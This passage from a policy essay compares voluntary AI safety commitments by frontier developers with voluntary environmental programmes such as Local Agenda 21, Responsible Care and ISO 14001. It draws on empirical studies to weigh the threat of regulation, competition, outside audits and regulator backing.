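Judging by LA21 alone, the threat of law seems unnecessary for adoption. Every Swedish municipality joined without such a threat, and British councils could not have prevented the coming legal duty to plan by adopting LA21.

Companies appear to behave differently. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, reviewed research on voluntary environmental programmes and found that companies join mainly to avoid the cost of regulation, to appeal to customers and other outsiders, and to act on their managers' own values. Companies that join tend to be larger, more polluting and more heavily regulated than those that do not. The review also describes a model by the economists Segerson and Miceli in which companies do more voluntarily as the threat of regulation grows.

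A made-up example shows the reasoning. Suppose a binding rule would cost a company $100 million, and voluntary action would reduce the chance of that rule from 50% to 20%. The company should be willing to spend up to $30 million on voluntary action:

(0.5 − 0.2) × $100 million = $30 million.

But if the rule never comes, companies that did nothing also benefit, so each would prefer the others to act. The incentive disappears too if the rule is certain to come or certain not to.

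Much of the AI record fits this reasoning. The White House commitments were, by their own terms, meant to last only until laws took effect. Anthropic agreed to share its Mythos model only shortly before the European Commission could demand access. It also cited slow government action when it withdrew its promise to pause.

The threat of law explains the Seoul commitments less well. Several American companies published their frameworks when a federal law had become unlikely, though they may have been preparing for the EU's AI Act. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is not strong evidence against this explanation, because signing could not have prevented a law that already bound Meta.

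### Where the comparison fails

Competition is the most serious difference. Anthropic cited it in its February 2026 policy as the reason for not promising to pause alone, and the LA21 cases include no similar problem. The difference is much smaller for commitments that do not delay a product. Publishing a framework, testing a model and rewarding people who report flaws cost little compared with training a frontier model, and business customers may prefer a supplier that does these things. LA21 can therefore suggest what leads companies to publish a framework, but offers little guidance on whether they will follow it when that means losing time to a rival.

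LA21 also involved starting something, while a safety framework may require a company to stop. But LA21 plans were also supposed to restrain councils in land use, budgets and building permits, and they had the least effect there. Duma found similar unevenness among the eco-municipalities. Members used more low-emission vehicles and were more likely to collect food waste, but membership had no significant overall effect on wind power, and only the earliest members built more of it. A council can replace its vehicles through ordinary purchasing, whereas a wind farm needs land, investors and usually the tolerance of people nearby. If AI developers are similar, they will do more of what is cheap and routine than of what is expensive and disputed.

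There are also far fewer AI developers than municipalities. With 20 signers, chance could account for many of the apparent patterns, whereas Germany alone had thousands of municipalities to compare. But a small group may find it easier to cooperate. The economist Mancur Olson argued that one or two members of a small group may value a shared benefit so much that they will pay more than their share of its cost. King and Lenox apply this argument to the American chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They think Du Pont was in this position because it had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation, and the largest AI developers may be too.

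A high rate of adoption is also worth less if one careless developer can cause most of the harm. Coglianese and Nash measure a programme's effect by the number of participants and the average effect on each. That works for waste or pollution, where every reduction adds to the total, but it can mislead when the main danger is a single disaster. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing one in a given year, and a tenth has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

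1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.95) ≈ 5.9%.

If the nine careful developers all halve their risk, it falls only to about 5.4%, even though 90% of developers have taken part.

The example assumes that the careless developer is also the most dangerous one. A company with less capable models can do less damage, so safeguards at the leading companies matter more than the number of those companies suggests. But a company a few months behind will soon have models as capable as today's leading ones. Careful companies still have a motive to restrain careless ones, since a disaster at one company could bring strict regulation for all.

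Finally, companies answer to their owners, while councils answer to voters. Voters held councils to their LA21 plans less than one might expect. British residents in deprived areas generally did not recognise the name, and American voters who took an interest in ICLEI often demanded that their city leave it. Companies also face pressure from staff, customers and regulators. But pressure from owners is a weaker safeguard than pressure from even inattentive voters. Residents live with the results of their town's plan, whereas a disaster caused by an AI model could fall mostly on people who own no shares in the company and have never used its products.

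### Responsible Care

Trade associations seldom set environmental rules for their own members. Nash, in separate work, observes that such codes appear in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, and the American chemical industry was one of these. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association introduced a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

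Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. Like the Seoul commitments, it let each company set its own targets. A member had to keep reducing its waste and emissions, for instance, but could decide by how much. Members assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote their study.

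King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used data on toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Large and well-known firms were more likely to take part, and so were firms that polluted more than others in their sector.

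Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The study is weak evidence that Responsible Care did harm, but King and Lenox found no sign that it helped. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report large reductions that the programme did not cause. AI developers can similarly report safety work that they would have done anyway.

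Later research on pollution found worse results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies choose whether to join, which can distort a simple comparison, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger based their estimates on factors that should affect membership but not pollution directly, such as whether a firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. They estimate that the programme raised a participating plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside it.

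In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gives an estimate of only 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A company's own interests may explain why accidents fell and pollution did not. An accident can destroy the company's plant and injure its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm people outside it. If AI developers respond the same way, they will do more to prevent the theft of their models than to limit harm to others. More of their frameworks cover the security of model weights than include conditions for halting development, which is consistent with this prediction.

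From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to be certified by an outside auditor. This should have helped if a lack of checking was the main problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents either.

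### ISO 14001 and outside audits

Results are more encouraging for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. A facility reviews its environmental practices, writes a plan, decides who is responsible for it, and usually pays an outside auditor to certify its system. The standard does not require the facility to show that it pollutes less.

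In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of air pollution rules, and estimate that certification reduced the share of time in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. They suggest that audits discouraged deliberate shirking, while the management system helped facilities that had broken rules through ignorance.

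Without a statistical correction for which facilities chose to seek certification, the difference between the two groups was much smaller. Certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. The correction is reasonable, because facilities with middling records were the most likely to join, but the estimated effect depends heavily on it. Potoski and Prakash also don't claim that the standard would work as well if the law were weaker.

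Other studies of ISO 14001 reached different conclusions. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, which covered thousands of American factories, found that the standard attracted companies with good environmental records and improved those records further. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 earlier studies that measured environmental results. Eight found an improvement, six found no significant difference, one had mixed results and one found that certification reduced energy efficiency. *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues, 2020) combined 53 studies of ISO 14001 and a similar EU scheme. It found a positive effect overall, which was stronger among companies that had held their certificates for longer.

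Programmes with outside audits have a better record than Responsible Care had before it required them, but the audits may not be the reason. Studies of ISO 14001 mostly compare companies that sought a certificate with companies that did not, and well-managed companies may be more willing to seek one. Responsible Care imposed audits on companies that were already members, which makes it a better test of what auditing itself does. Auditors in both schemes look mainly at management systems, and a company with an orderly system can still have unambitious targets.

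Some researchers think the usual evaluation methods understate the effects of voluntary programmes. Matisoff (2015) argues in *Sources of specification errors in the assessment of voluntary environmental programs* that these methods may control for the mechanisms through which a programme works. If a programme reduces pollution by persuading companies to hire environmental staff, for example, comparing only companies with equal numbers of such staff would hide its effect.

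Even the favourable estimates are usually modest. An overview in Resources (2007), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, found effects between zero and 10% for energy programmes, and up to 28% when it included a toxic chemicals programme. That programme, the US government's 33/50, asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The AI commitments set no comparable numerical targets that a company could clearly miss.

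### Which programme the AI commitments resemble

Coglianese and Nash distinguish programmes that a government designs, agreements that it negotiates with companies, and codes that an industry writes for itself. The White House and Seoul commitments came from governments, but they operate most like an industry code, Responsible Care as it was before 2005.

| Programme | Who sets the targets | Outside check | Consequence of falling short |
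|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Each company | None required | Expulsion, in theory |
| ISO 14001 | Each company | Yearly audit to keep a certificate | Possible loss of the certificate |
| Seoul commitments | Each company | None required | Criticism |
| EU code of practice | Each company, within legal duties | AI Office and independent evaluators | Fines, if the company also breaches the AI Act |

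One advantage of the Seoul commitments over Responsible Care is that anyone can read the published frameworks, whereas a chemical company's self-assessment went to its trade association. But outsiders could measure a chemical plant's emissions from public records, and no comparable record exists of the risk an AI model creates. A company can therefore gain a good reputation by signing while outsiders struggle to tell whether it deserves one, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen".

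Several of these researchers believe voluntary programmes need the backing of a regulator. Coglianese and Nash conclude that such programmes work best when government has the resources to verify what companies report and a binding rule is a real possibility. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article about King's research, adds that campaign groups can also apply pressure, and that successful programmes give members a forum for revising the rules.

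King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, whose Institute of Nuclear Power Operations set safety standards for the companies that run reactors. Joseph Rees, whom they cite, credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation limited economic competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that could close a plant. The institute twice gave the Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown.

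AI developers are also few, but they compete hard, and the Seoul commitments do not assign anyone, including the Frontier Model Forum, to report a company that breaks them. The EU's AI Office comes closest to the Commission's role, because it can hold competing developers to the same legal duties. A developer that delays a model to meet those duties would fall less far behind its rivals if they also sell in Europe and the Office can check what they report.
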